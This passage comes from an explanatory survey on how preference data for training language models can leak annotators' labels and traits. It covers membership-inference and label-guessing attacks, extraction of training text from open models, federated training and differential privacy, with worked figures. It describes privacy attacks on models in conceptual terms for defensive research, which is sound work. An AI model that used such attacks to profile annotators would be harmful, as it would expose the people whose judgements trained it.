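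An observer can still make many mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93. If the scores of training pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between their peaks catches about 85% of the training pairs and wrongly flags about 15% of the others. If only one in 20 tested pairs was in the training data, fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be training pairs.

Neither dataset contains labels from identified annotators. In the Stack Exchange data, the chosen answer is the one with more votes, so each label combines many people's votes. In the film-review data, the chosen text is the one with positive sentiment. A successful test therefore showed which data the developer had used but revealed nothing about any voter or reviewer. With labels from paid annotators, the same test could confirm that a particular judgement went into a model, but only to an observer who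 already had that judgement.

### Why DPO leaked more than PPO

Feng and colleagues argue that DPO fits the answers in its dataset more closely than methods that use a reward model, because it trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The better a model fits its training pairs compared with other pairs, the easier they are to recognise. Their mathematical argument leaves out the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, so it gives better support for which approach is riskier than for how much riskier it is. The argument also implies that smaller datasets carry a higher risk.

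PPO's protection did not obviously reduce quality. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral 7B scored slightly higher on average with the reward model than the DPO version. This comparison favours PPO, however, because PPO trains a model to raise that kind of score.

The film-review results show that the task matters as well as the training method. The models only had to learn to write positive text, and after a fifth of one pass through the data, Mistral 7B with DPO could already tell chosen answers from rejected ones over 90% of the time. A model that has learned such a simple rule treats unseen pairs much like training pairs, so an observer has little difference to detect. By the same reasoning, an unusual choice may be more exposed than one that follows a common taste, because a general rule would not explain it, though Feng and colleagues did not test this.

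Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, which tested for a different kind of leak. They used 6,554 artificial Python programs to check whether models reproduced text from their training examples. Some of the programs included invented file paths containing a person's name. To avoid counting code that any capable model would write, they compared the results with those of a control model that had not seen the examples.

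Programs used only to train the reward model were unlikely to reappear in the final model's output. Training directly on preferences with IPO, a relative of DPO, made such reproduction more likely. But if a model had memorised an example during its initial fine-tuning, it usually still reproduced the example after RLHF. InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers for that stage, so using a reward model later would probably have done little to hide their writing.

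Feng and colleagues also tested only the final language models, so the low PPO figures don't cover the reward model, which learns directly from the labels. A developer who publishes the reward model as well might expose more.

### Guessing which answer the annotator chose

PREMIA requires the observer to know the label. Jiang and colleagues tested an observer who has the prompt and both answers and must guess which one the annotator preferred. The observer picks the answer whose probability rose by the larger factor between the base model and the trained model.

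A correct guess about a label does not prove that the model leaked it. Suppose the developer leaves all of A-0417's labels out of training. If most other annotators prefer polite answers, the model will still learn to favour polite answers, and an observer may correctly guess from it that A-0417 chose a polite answer over a rude one. The guess relies on a taste that A-0417 shares with other people, so A-0417 could not have prevented it by refusing to take part.

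Researchers call this generalisation: the model applies what it learned from some pairs to others. To separate it from memorisation, Jiang and colleagues measure how much training improves the observer's guesses on training pairs, then subtract the improvement on unseen pairs. They call the result the memorisation advantage. This example uses invented figures:

| | Training pairs | Unseen pairs |
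|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses with the trained model | 76% | 65% |
| Correct guesses with the base model | 55% | 54% |
| Improvement | 21 points | 11 points |

The memorisation advantage is 21 − 11 = 10 percentage points. The base model was not trained on the labels, so the observer guesses whichever answer that model gives a higher probability. Subtracting the base model's results removes what an observer could work out from the text without any preference training. It also corrects the estimate if the training pairs happened to be slightly easier to guess.

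Jiang and colleagues measured the memorisation advantage of ordinary DPO as a baseline for PrivDPO, their private version of the method.

| Dataset | What it contains | Memorisation advantage of ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers | 9.76 points |
| TL;DR | 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | 7.36 points |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers | 9.58 points |

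People labeled Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, but an AI model labeled UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback figure therefore shows that labels can leak, but not that any person was exposed.

DPO made only one pass through the data in these experiments, so a model can retain something of a label after seeing it once. Part of the advantage may come from the fine-tuning on preferred answers that developers usually do before DPO, which also makes those answers likelier. The observer compares the final model with the base model, so the measurement includes both steps. In Feng and colleagues' Stack Exchange experiment, Mistral 7B with only the earlier fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.55, which suggests that DPO itself causes most of the leak.

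Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as a lower-bound check, because a more sophisticated observer might do better. The average also does not show whether labels for unpopular answers leak more or less than others. An observer can often guess that an annotator chose the popular answer even if the model did not memorise that choice, but an unpopular choice is exposed only if the model memorised it. Annotators who made unpopular choices may also be harmed more by exposure.

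Even with a 10-point advantage, an observer would need a very large number of labels to profile one annotator. In the earlier 60/40 example, neither style is more popular overall, so the model has no shared preference to learn, and an observer can guess only 50% of unseen labels correctly. With a 10-point advantage, the observer can guess 60% of training labels correctly.

The observer's guesses about a member of the formal group would then be "formal" 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 48% for a member of the casual group. At those rates, the observer would need an average of about 920 labels, instead of 36, to reach odds of 19 to 1, even if all members of each group were alike. The observer would also need a list of the pairs that this person judged, which the model does not provide.

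### Recovering text from open models

An observer must already have a pair's text to test the pair or guess its label. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that an observer can sometimes get this text from the model itself. They generated large amounts of text with open models and compared it with the models' published training data. Some of the output matched training examples word for word, and much more matched closely in meaning.

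The number of matches they found depended heavily on what counted as a match. In one case, a model reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. A comparison of characters would have missed this match. Comparing meanings revealed at least ten times as many matches, by a conservative estimate. A model trained on the recovered text performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data.

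One of the models, trained with PPO to solve maths problems, repeated some of its training questions exactly. Its training used questions with known answers instead of annotators' preferences, so this result does not contradict the low PPO figures for preference pairs. But it suggests that a training method can protect labels well without protecting prompts.

Barbero and colleagues recovered questions and answers, not preference labels or information about annotators. Their findings matter most for people who write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because a model could repeat a prompt even if the developer had kept the dataset private. An unusual personal story is probably less at risk than a standard maths problem, because models were much more likely to memorise an example if similar ones appeared elsewhere in the training data. The method does not work directly on closed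 models, which give users less control over the input.

### Traces of the annotators as a group

PREMIA and the memorisation advantage both concern single pairs, and so potentially the individuals who judged them. Recovered text concerns whoever wrote it. A model might also reveal something about its annotators as a group, such as which country most of them live in. Inferring this would be property inference, which does not require the model to have memorised anyone's labels. It would rely on the annotators' shared tastes, which the memorisation advantage deliberately leaves out.

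In *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, a small study, Stanford students tried to detect annotators' country. They tested whether a model can learn a group's preferences from neutral conversations and apply them to unrelated subjects. They used DPO to train four versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one each for the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. Each version learned from about 600 preference pairs from neutral PRISM conversations.

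The US and UK versions then generated 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts. A classifier used 22 features of each answer, such as length and punctuation, to predict which version had generated it. It was right 52.67% of the time, with a spread of 9.57 percentage points between tests. Since 150 of the answers came from the US version, always guessing "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

The students also compared the models' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country. No model was reliably closer to opinions in its own country. All four were closer to opinions in the US and UK than to those in Chile and Mexico, probably because the original model already had that tendency and 600 pairs were too few to change it.

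These results are very weak evidence that annotators' country leaves no trace in the model. The model was tiny, and only one version was trained per country, so any difference between versions, or lack of one, could be due to chance in training. In *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, one of the students acknowledges that confounders and random noise could easily have affected the results.

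Other researchers did find differences when they tested models on the same quality that people had judged. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared models trained on different groups' feedback about toxicity and emotional awareness:

| Feedback from | Compared with feedback from | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
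| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Women | Men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |

All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across seven model architectures. But training on feedback about one quality did not significantly change the other. This fits the student study, which looked for changes in opinions that the training conversations had not covered. A trained model may reflect its annotators' group tastes mainly in the kind of answer they judged.

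An outsider would find it hard to infer from these differences who a model's annotators were. The researchers could compare models that differed only in whose feedback they were trained on. But an outsider who finds that a chatbot scores low on toxicity cannot tell from the score whether its annotators were mostly women or the developer filtered out toxic text. To find out, the outsider would have to train comparison models on feedback from known groups and know a lot about how the developer trained the original.

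A model's opinions can also change in ways that have no obvious connection to its training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political views differed greatly from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear liberal or conservative leaning. The experiment did not use annotators' labels, but it suggests that an observer could easily misread a change in a model's politics as a clue to where its annotators live.

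*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that labels from a biased judge model can carry unrelated traits into the model trained on them. Human annotators rarely all share one consistent bias, so their labels may transmit such traits much more weakly.

A finding about a group can reveal one member's preferences if the group is small enough. If one annotator supplied most of the labels on a medical topic, the preferences the model learned on that topic would be largely theirs. The personal codes in PRISM-X are an extreme case. Each code summarises a single participant's judgements, so an observer who obtained one would not need to separate that person's preferences from everyone else's.

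## Pooling the labels of several annotators

A developer can also protect annotators by combining their labels, so that other people see a group's judgement rather than one person's. The simplest way is to publish only the majority's choice for each pair. Alternatively, the developer can train one reward model on everyone's labels and release only the model. In federated training, the labels stay on the annotators' own devices, and the developer receives only updates to the model.

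### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five people judge the same pair, each chooses answer A with probability 0.6, and the publisher releases only the winner. One person's choice decides the result if the other four split two against two. The probability of that is

6 × 0.6² × 0.4² ≈ 0.35

where 6 is the number of ways to pick the two who chose A. With 25 people, the other 24 split evenly about 10% of the time.

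An observer who already knows how the other four voted, perhaps as a colleague, can therefore work out the fifth person's choice from the result in about 35% of votes. An observer who knows only the result learns less. Before seeing it, they would give any one voter a 60% chance of having chosen A.

| People voting | One person decides the result | Chance a given person chose A, if A won | Chance a given person chose A, if B won |
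|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 48% | 78% | 27% |
| 5 | 35% | 72% | 34% |
| 25 | 10% | 63% | 45% |

Pooling doesn't guarantee privacy, because the protection depends on how the other annotators voted and what the observer knows about them. A guarantee also requires adding random noise to the count. Publishing the exact count reveals even more about individual votes. About 9% of these five-person votes would be unanimous, which would reveal everyone's choice, and an observer who knows four of the votes could always work out the fifth.

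An observer can combine pooled results over time, as with single labels. In the earlier 60/40 example, suppose a member of group F always votes with four people drawn at random from both groups. The formal answer then wins about 54% of the votes that person takes part in, compared with 46% for a member of group C. If members of each group are all alike, an observer needs about 261 results on average to reach odds of 19 to 1, compared with 36 individual labels. With 25 voters, the observer needs about 1,400 results. The observer also needs a list of who judged which pair, which the publisher can leave out.

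Majority voting amplifies a taste that the voters share, which makes property inference easier when the annotators come from one group. If all five voters belong to F, the formal answer wins 68% of the time, although each of them chooses it only 60% of the time. With 25 voters from F, it wins 85% of the time.

In many preference datasets, including most of PRISM, only one person judged each pair, so there are no labels to pool. The Community Alignment prompts with at least ten judges are an exception. Collecting five judgements per pair would cost about five times as much, or cover a fifth as many pairs for the same money.

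### One model for everyone, or a part for each annotator

Pooling labels in a model does not reliably hide them, although a reward model trained on everyone's labels can average over similar pairs even if no two people judged the same one. Jiang and colleagues measured a memorisation advantage in models trained on many annotators' labels. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained a small model with DPO on a pool of 1,000 pairs, and a version of the PREMIA test distinguished training pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.80.

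Some models keep a separate component for each annotator, which exposes individuals more directly. In the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues on toxic comments, 5,002 annotators shared one language model, but each had a separate final layer of 1,538 numbers learned only from that person's ratings. Anyone who had the model's files and knew which layer belonged to a person could estimate how that person would rate a new comment, even without the original ratings.

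One proposal is to include more annotators. Earlier models of this type had 18 and 82, and Orlikowski and colleagues showed that thousands are feasible. Having more annotators makes it harder to guess which layer belongs to whom, but each layer reveals just as much about its annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues add that better privacy also requires combining the individual predictions effectively, which they did not study. If a company released only the average of the 5,002 predictions, users would learn little about any one annotator, but an employee with the files could still look at each layer.

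Another proposal is to do without annotator IDs. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how offensive individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave a language model the text along with different information about the annotator, including answers to a survey about the annotator's experiences with and opinions of online content.

| Information about the annotator | Average error in predicted rating |
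|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Race, social media use and opinion on toxic posts | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Three answers worked as well as the full set of demographics, so a company could ask far fewer personal questions. The model was better at using descriptions in words than arbitrary codes, which probably explains the poor result for IDs. An earlier system that used both demographics and IDs had an error of 0.61 on the same data.

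But a model without IDs can still single people out. The dataset had no IDs, so the researchers made their own by numbering each distinct set of survey and demographic answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets fitted more than one annotator, so the full answers identified people almost as well as an ID would. The short version is safer, because each possible combination of the three answers had 31 annotators on average. But the standard deviation was 142, so a few combinations were very common and many were probably rare. Survey answers can also give clues about traits the survey never asked about, as Jaggi and colleagues' results for race and gender suggested.

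All these results concern ratings of single comments. The approach may work less well for preference pairs, since demographics did not help predict choices in PRISM.

### Keeping labels on the annotator's device

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to several devices. Each device trains the model on its owner's labels and sends back the changed parameters. The server averages these and begins another round. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) reports that FedRLHF keeps the feedback and the reward function on the device. In FedBiscuit, another method, each device trains a small model to choose between two answers, and the server combines these models.

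The main benefit is that the developer has no file of labels for a thief to steal or an employee to read. But a model update depends on the labels and sometimes reveals them completely.

Suppose an update is based on one pair, and the model scores answer A one point above answer B. If the annotator chose A, training pushes the parameters in the direction that raises A's score relative to B's, with a strength of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If the annotator chose B, training pushes them in the opposite direction, with a strength of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Both directions lie on the same line, and Jiang and colleagues show for DPO that this line depends only on the prompt and the two answers. A server that knows the text can therefore calculate the line and determine the label from the update's direction along it.

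Real updates combine many pairs and several training steps, which makes the labels harder to recover. Recovery may still be possible, because an update usually contains far more numbers than its owner has labels. The server could use cryptography to see only the sum of the updates, but if few devices take part in each round, the sum mixes only a few people's labels.

Research on image classifiers shows that gradients can reveal training labels. *CENSOR* (2025) explains that in a standard classifier's last layer, only the correct label's part of the gradient (the signal used to update the parameters) is negative, so an attacker can identify the label by its sign. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) takes it as established that attackers can often recover labels this way, and focuses on reconstructing the images. For language models, *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) warns that a server could use updates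 to infer whether a device had trained on a particular example.

There is much less evidence about preference data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) tested what federated language models leak in their output, but left RLHF and DPO for future work. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a federated preference system for models that answer questions about images. In their design, each participant keeps a private reward model and sends the server only scores for particular answers. A small shared model, called a router, selects which participant's reward model to use.

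The attacks failed. One used the scores to guess which pairs a reward model had trained on, and its AUC was 49% to 51%, no better than chance. Another reconstructed images from the router's updates, but their similarity to the originals was at most 0.03, where identical images score 1.

These results provide little evidence about annotators' labels, because the participants were datasets and tasks, such as reading diagrams, rather than people. The router's initial training also treats the chosen and rejected answers identically, so the updates from that stage could not have revealed a label. A server that can request scores can learn a participant's preferences without knowing any training pair, for example by submitting two answers about abortion and seeing which scores higher.

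Some federated methods are designed to infer people's tastes. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) groups people by preference to prevent large groups from dominating the shared model. Every 20 rounds, each device tests several models on its owner's labels and joins the group whose model fits best. In a simulation of 40 people who preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones, the method recovered all four groups exactly without the server receiving any labels.

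It also did slightly better than ordinary federated training on 34 real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, predicting 64.4% of their choices correctly instead of 63.0%. Nobody knows whether these annotators fall into distinct groups, and accuracy varied between them by far more than 1.4 points.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each device summarises its owner's preferences in a 256-byte profile, made up of 32 numbers and 32 more for how uncertain those numbers are. The server sorts people by these profiles and sends the profiles to other participants' devices. In a test where half the simulated participants had labels about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, the profiles clearly separated the two groups. The paper describes the method as privacy-preserving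 because no raw data leaves the device, but it does not test what the profiles reveal.

Personalisation can instead happen on each person's own device. When Kim and colleagues trained one shared model on four groups of equal size, opposing tastes largely cancelled out, and the model correctly predicted only 50.4% of choices. After ten more training steps on each person's device, it predicted 93%. The personal model never has to leave the device, although the server still receives individual updates while training the shared one.

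### Minority views and individual privacy

Pooling protects each annotator by making their label matter less, which can also hide a minority's view. Suppose a comment offends everyone in a group that makes up 20% of annotators, and nobody else. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would call it offensive about 6% of the time. With 25 annotators, which would protect each person better, that falls to less than 0.05%, so the pooled label would almost never reflect the minority's view.

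Pooled reward models can have the same problem. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 30 of the 40 people preferred elementary answers and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. Before any personalization, the shared model predicted 98% of one majority group's choices but only about 10% of one minority group's.

Researchers who study disagreement want individual labels and annotators' traits. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a guide to documenting annotation, warns that releasing only a majority label can exclude minority annotators' perspectives. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people targeted by a hateful comment often know best whether it is harmful. Their full model identified the targeted group and predicted its members' average rating with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about individuals. A publisher also cannot know in advance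 which groups will disagree, so the totals it chooses to release may be useless for later research questions.

The best argument for releasing less is that members of these same minorities are the easiest to find in a dataset, because their traits are rare, and may have the most to lose. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves and annotating at all. Díaz and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project adds marginalised people to a dataset without enough thought about how others will use it. People who fear exposure may also give safer answers or refuse to take part, and the dataset would then represent them badly even if every label were published.

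One compromise is to publish results for groups instead of individuals. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset makers to describe their annotators in aggregate and to consider analysing whether groups disagree systematically. A publisher could also withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people. The data that Fleisig and colleagues used has five annotators per comment, so a publisher would have to combine many comments on the same subject to reach ten members of a small group. This would show that the group disagrees about a subject, but not which comments caused the disagreement.

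Minimum group sizes also fail if readers can subtract one figure from another. If the publisher reports that six of ten annotators chose answer A, and that five of the nine non-Catholics did, then the one Catholic chose A. The publisher has to withhold the figure for the non-Catholics too.

A publisher can preserve more detail through controlled access, releasing pooled labels to everyone and individual labels only to researchers who apply and agree to conditions. Something similar may already happen informally. Fleisig and colleagues and Orlikowski and colleagues both thank Deepak Kumar, one of the creators of the toxic-comment dataset, for access to it. Controlled access greatly reduces the number of possible observers, but it doesn't limit what each approved researcher can infer. It also lets the publisher decide who may study disagreement, so it could refuse researchers who want to show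 that its own model ignores a minority.

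## Mathematical guarantees from adding noise to labels

Pooling protects an annotator only if other people's votes happen to hide theirs. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds regardless of how the others voted or what the observer already knows. It makes a computation partly random to limit how much any one entry in a dataset can affect the result.

Label differential privacy protects only the labels and treats the prompts and answers as public. Take two datasets that are identical except for one preference label. For every set S of possible results, the training procedure must satisfy

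P(result from dataset 1 is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from dataset 2 is in S) + δ

and the same with the datasets swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set it to one in 100,000 in their experiments. Full differential privacy uses the same formula, but the two datasets may differ in a whole record, including its text.

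The formula limits how much a result can change an observer's odds. Suppose the observer knows every other label in the dataset and thinks A-0417 is equally likely to have chosen answer 1 or answer 2. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no result can make the observer more than about 73% sure of either answer, which is odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. An observer who started out 60% sure of answer 1, because most people prefer it, would end up between about 36% and 80% sure.

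### Flipping labels at random

The simplest way to meet the definition is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to stop people giving evasive answers in surveys. Before anyone records a label, a program keeps it with probability

k = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise flips it. At ε = 1 the program keeps a label with probability 0.73, and at ε = 0.5 with probability 0.62. Keeping 73% of labels has the same effect as replacing 54% of them with coin tosses, since half of the tosses would match the true label anyway. Annotators can always say that the program flipped their choice.

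The method also works when annotators choose among several answers. With four answers and ε = 1, Chowdhury and colleagues' version keeps the annotator's favourite 48% of the time and replaces it with each of the other three answers 17% of the time.

In the earlier 60/40 example, noise at ε = 1 moves the two groups' rates to 54.6% and 45.4%. An observer who sees one person's noised labels then needs about 172 of them on average, instead of 36, to reach odds of 19 to 1.

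The noise also makes the labels less useful to the developer. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) shows that n noised labels are about as useful as ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² × n true ones. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| ε per label | Chance of keeping a label | Largest change in the odds from one label | Labels needed to infer the group | Noised labels worth one true label |
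|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | No limit | 36 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 times | 36 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 times | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 times | 172 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 times | 613 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 times | 14,700 | 401 |

Noise slows learning from the labels by almost the same factor for the observer and the developer. But the developer can recruit more annotators to compensate, while an observer who wants to profile one person has only that person's labels.

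The noise doesn't change what an observer could learn from unlimited labels. If personal rates within each group vary by 10 points, an observer with enough noised labels could still guess a person's group correctly 84% of the time, the same as without noise.

Firm opinions are also much easier to detect than mild ones. If the two groups always chose opposite sides of a question, the observer would need only about six noised labels at ε = 1. And if a developer asked a consistent annotator the same question 25 times and added fresh noise each time, the majority of the recorded answers would match the annotator's true choice more than 99% of the time. A program can prevent this by storing the first noised answer and reusing it.

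### Correcting for the flips

If a developer trained on noised labels in the ordinary way, the reward model would learn preferences that are too weak. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A. After noise at ε = 1, only 68% of the recorded labels favour A, so the model would score A about 0.8 points higher than the other answer instead of 2.2.

The developer knows the probability of a flip and can build it into the prediction. If p is the model's probability that an annotator truly prefers A, the probability that the record shows A is

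k × p + (1 − k) × (1 − p)

The developer then looks for scores that make the recorded labels likely under this formula. If 68% of the recorded labels favor A, the best fit is a p of 90%.

Chowdhury and colleagues could prove that this method worked well only if ε was above a certain threshold, which depends on how large the reward model's scores can get. They therefore designed a different loss:

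loss = k × (ordinary loss for the recorded choice) − (1 − k) × (ordinary loss for the other choice)

Suppose the model scores A two points above B. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. With noise at ε = 1, the new loss is −0.48 if the recorded label is A and 1.52 if it is B. When an annotator truly chose A, the recorded label is A 73% of the time, so the new loss averages about 0.06, which is 0.46 times the ordinary loss for A. The same factor applies to every pair, so on average the new loss is lowest for the same scores as the ordinary loss on the true labels.

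Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that the first method also gets close to the best possible accuracy at any ε, so the special loss is unnecessary. They also point out that nothing a developer later does with the noised labels can weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as no step uses the true labels.

Correcting for the flips also magnifies errors that enter the data after the noise is added. At ε = 1, the correction adjusts a recorded share of 54.6% back to 60%, which multiplies its distance from 50% by about 2.2. Weng and colleagues' bounds show the same factor for sabotage. Tampering with labels after the program has added noise can do about 2.2 times as much damage as tampering with the same number beforehand. A dishonest annotator who bypasses the program on their own device would have this advantage.

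### Who adds the noise

Randomised response suits the local model, in which the developer never sees the true labels. In the central model, the developer holds the true labels and adds noise during training, so that the finished reward model reveals little about any one label. Both guarantees protect annotators from people who see only the finished model, but only the local guarantee protects them from an employee who reads the label file or a thief who copies it.

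Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how much accuracy each arrangement costs. They assume the linear reward described earlier, with d weights that the developer has to estimate from n labels. Leaving out constants, the error in the weights is

- without privacy: √(d/n)
- extra error in the local model: √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1)
- extra error in the central model: √d / (εn)

More weights mean more error, because they all have to be estimated from the same labels. A smaller ε also means more error, because it requires more noise. The central and local models differ mainly in how the error depends on n, the number of labels. If a developer collects four times as many labels, the ordinary error and the extra local error both halve, but the extra central error falls to a quarter. With 10,000 labels and ε = 1, the formulas give an extra error of 1% of the ordinary error in the central model and 58% in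 the local model. The missing constants could change both percentages, but the extra central error would still shrink faster as the dataset grew.

Privacy adds less error in the central model because the developer adds noise once instead of to every label. Chowdhury and colleagues' method adds a random term to the total loss and finds the weights that minimise the sum. The privacy guarantee holds only if the developer finds the exact minimum, which real training rarely does, though adding a little more noise to the final weights can fix this. The central formula is also less certain than the local one because, even under favourable conditions, the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove is about d times the theoretical minimum.

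In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial labels and up to 10 weights, training without privacy had the smallest error, followed by the central method and then the local one. A real reward model has far more than 10 weights, so the simulations confirm only the order of the methods.

In the central model, the loss of accuracy can almost disappear when many people judge the same pairs. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, add random noise to the share of annotators who preferred each answer. They prove that with enough data, the chance of picking the wrong answer falls about as fast as it would without privacy protection.

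The noise shrinks as more people judge each pair. With ε = 0.5 and δ of one in 100,000, their formula gives the noise a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point when 1,000 people judge a pair, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of about 1.5 points. With 10 people, it is 97 points, which makes the result useless. Most pairs in PRISM have only one judge, so a developer would have to learn from similar pairs together.

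### Protecting one label and protecting a person

All of these guarantees protect one label at a time, which researchers call item-level privacy. An annotator who gives 100 labels, each with ε = 1, has a total budget of 100. The guarantee then allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, and that limit is too loose to guarantee the person any useful protection. The 60/40 example shows that the actual risk may be much lower than this limit, but that depends on how sharply groups differ, and the guarantee is supposed to hold without such assumptions.

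User-level privacy protects everything one annotator contributed by comparing two datasets that differ in all of that person's labels. With a total privacy budget of 1, those labels can together change an observer's odds by a factor of at most 2.7. If 5% of annotators belong to a group, the labels could raise an observer's estimate that a particular person is a member from 5% to at most 12.5%.

The easiest way to achieve this with randomised response is to divide the budget among the person's labels. With 100 labels and a total budget of 1, each label gets ε = 0.01, and the program keeps it with probability 0.5025, which is almost a coin toss. It takes about 40,000 such labels to match one true label.

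The cost therefore depends on how a project spreads its work. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 labels and gives every annotator a total budget of 1:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Chance of keeping a label | Worth in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 73% | About 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 52% | About 250 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50.25% | 2.5 |

Few developers could recruit 100,000 people to give one judgement each. InstructGPT's 40 contractors each ranked answers to hundreds of prompts, so user-level randomised response would have made their labels too noisy to be useful.

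Zhang and colleagues prove how this method's error grows and compare it with the error of their own method, AUP-RLHF. In their formulas, n is the number of annotators and m is the number of labels from each. The table again leaves out constants, and its last column applies when the number of annotators is fixed.

| | Error | Effect of going from 25 to 100 labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | (d/ε) × √(m/n) | Doubles |
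| AUP-RLHF | d/√(mn) + d√d/(√m × nε) | Halves |
| Least possible error for any method | d/√(mn) + √d/(√m × nε) | Halves |

With randomised response, asking each annotator for more labels makes the model worse, because the extra noise outweighs the extra information. AUP-RLHF improves with more labels per person, as does the theoretical minimum, but its privacy term is still d times larger than the minimum. The proof also assumes a simple loss function with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have.

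AUP-RLHF adds noise during training. At each step, it takes a batch of annotators and calculates, for each person, the average adjustment to the reward model that would better fit their labels. If everyone has the same underlying taste, these averages move closer together as each person provides more labels, because there is less random variation. One person can then shift the overall average only slightly, so a little noise is enough to hide their contribution.

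This is not a like-for-like comparison with randomised response, because AUP-RLHF needs the true labels. Some of its advantage comes from trusting the developer.

AUP-RLHF may also exclude minorities. It ignores an annotator whose average is close to those of fewer than half the batch. Suppose 10% of annotators share a taste that puts their averages far from everyone else's. Each of them is close to only 10% of the batch, so the method leaves them all out. If they make up 20%, training stops, because the method first checks that about 80% of pairs of annotators are close, and here only 68% would be. A developer could allow a larger distance between annotators, but would then have to add more noise.

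### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole group. If 54.6% of a large group's noised labels favour the formal answer at ε = 1, anyone who knows the flip rate can calculate that 60% of the true labels did. Researchers intend this, since a method that hid everything about the group would also hide what the developer wants to learn. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice from the US standards agency NIST on judging such guarantees. In slides introducing it, Near and colleagues define a privacy-preserving analysis as one that, among other things, reveals useful information about the population.

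Facts about a group can still affect its members. If a model shows that older Maltese annotators usually favour Sunday closing, an observer may guess that A-0417 does too. Under the guarantee, this isn't a leak, because the guess doesn't depend on A-0417's labels.

The same applies to guesses about single labels. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined models that label photographs. One model, trained with ε = 0.1, let an attacker recover 86.9% of the private training labels by running it on the training images. The model was also right about 87.6% of images it had never seen, so the attacker was using what it had learned about photographs in general, and the high recovery rate doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

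Wu, Zhou and colleagues prove that label differential privacy limits something narrower, which is the attacker's advantage over the best guess anyone could make without the training labels. The advantage can be at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε)

The guarantee limits an attacker's advantage to 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 points at ε = 0.5 and 46 points at ε = 1. Jiang and colleagues measured a memorisation advantage of 7 to 10 points in models trained with ordinary DPO and no privacy protection. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison shows that the guarantee is loose at ε = 1. It rules out only attacks far stronger than the one they tried, so it doesn't prove that the noise reduced the leak they measured. To guarantee an advantage below 10 points, a developer would need ε of about 0.2.

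Label differential privacy also doesn't hide who took part. Its definition compares datasets with the same people, prompts and answers, so a publisher could release the list of prompts each person judged without breaking the guarantee. The Netflix case suggests that such a list can be enough to single someone out.

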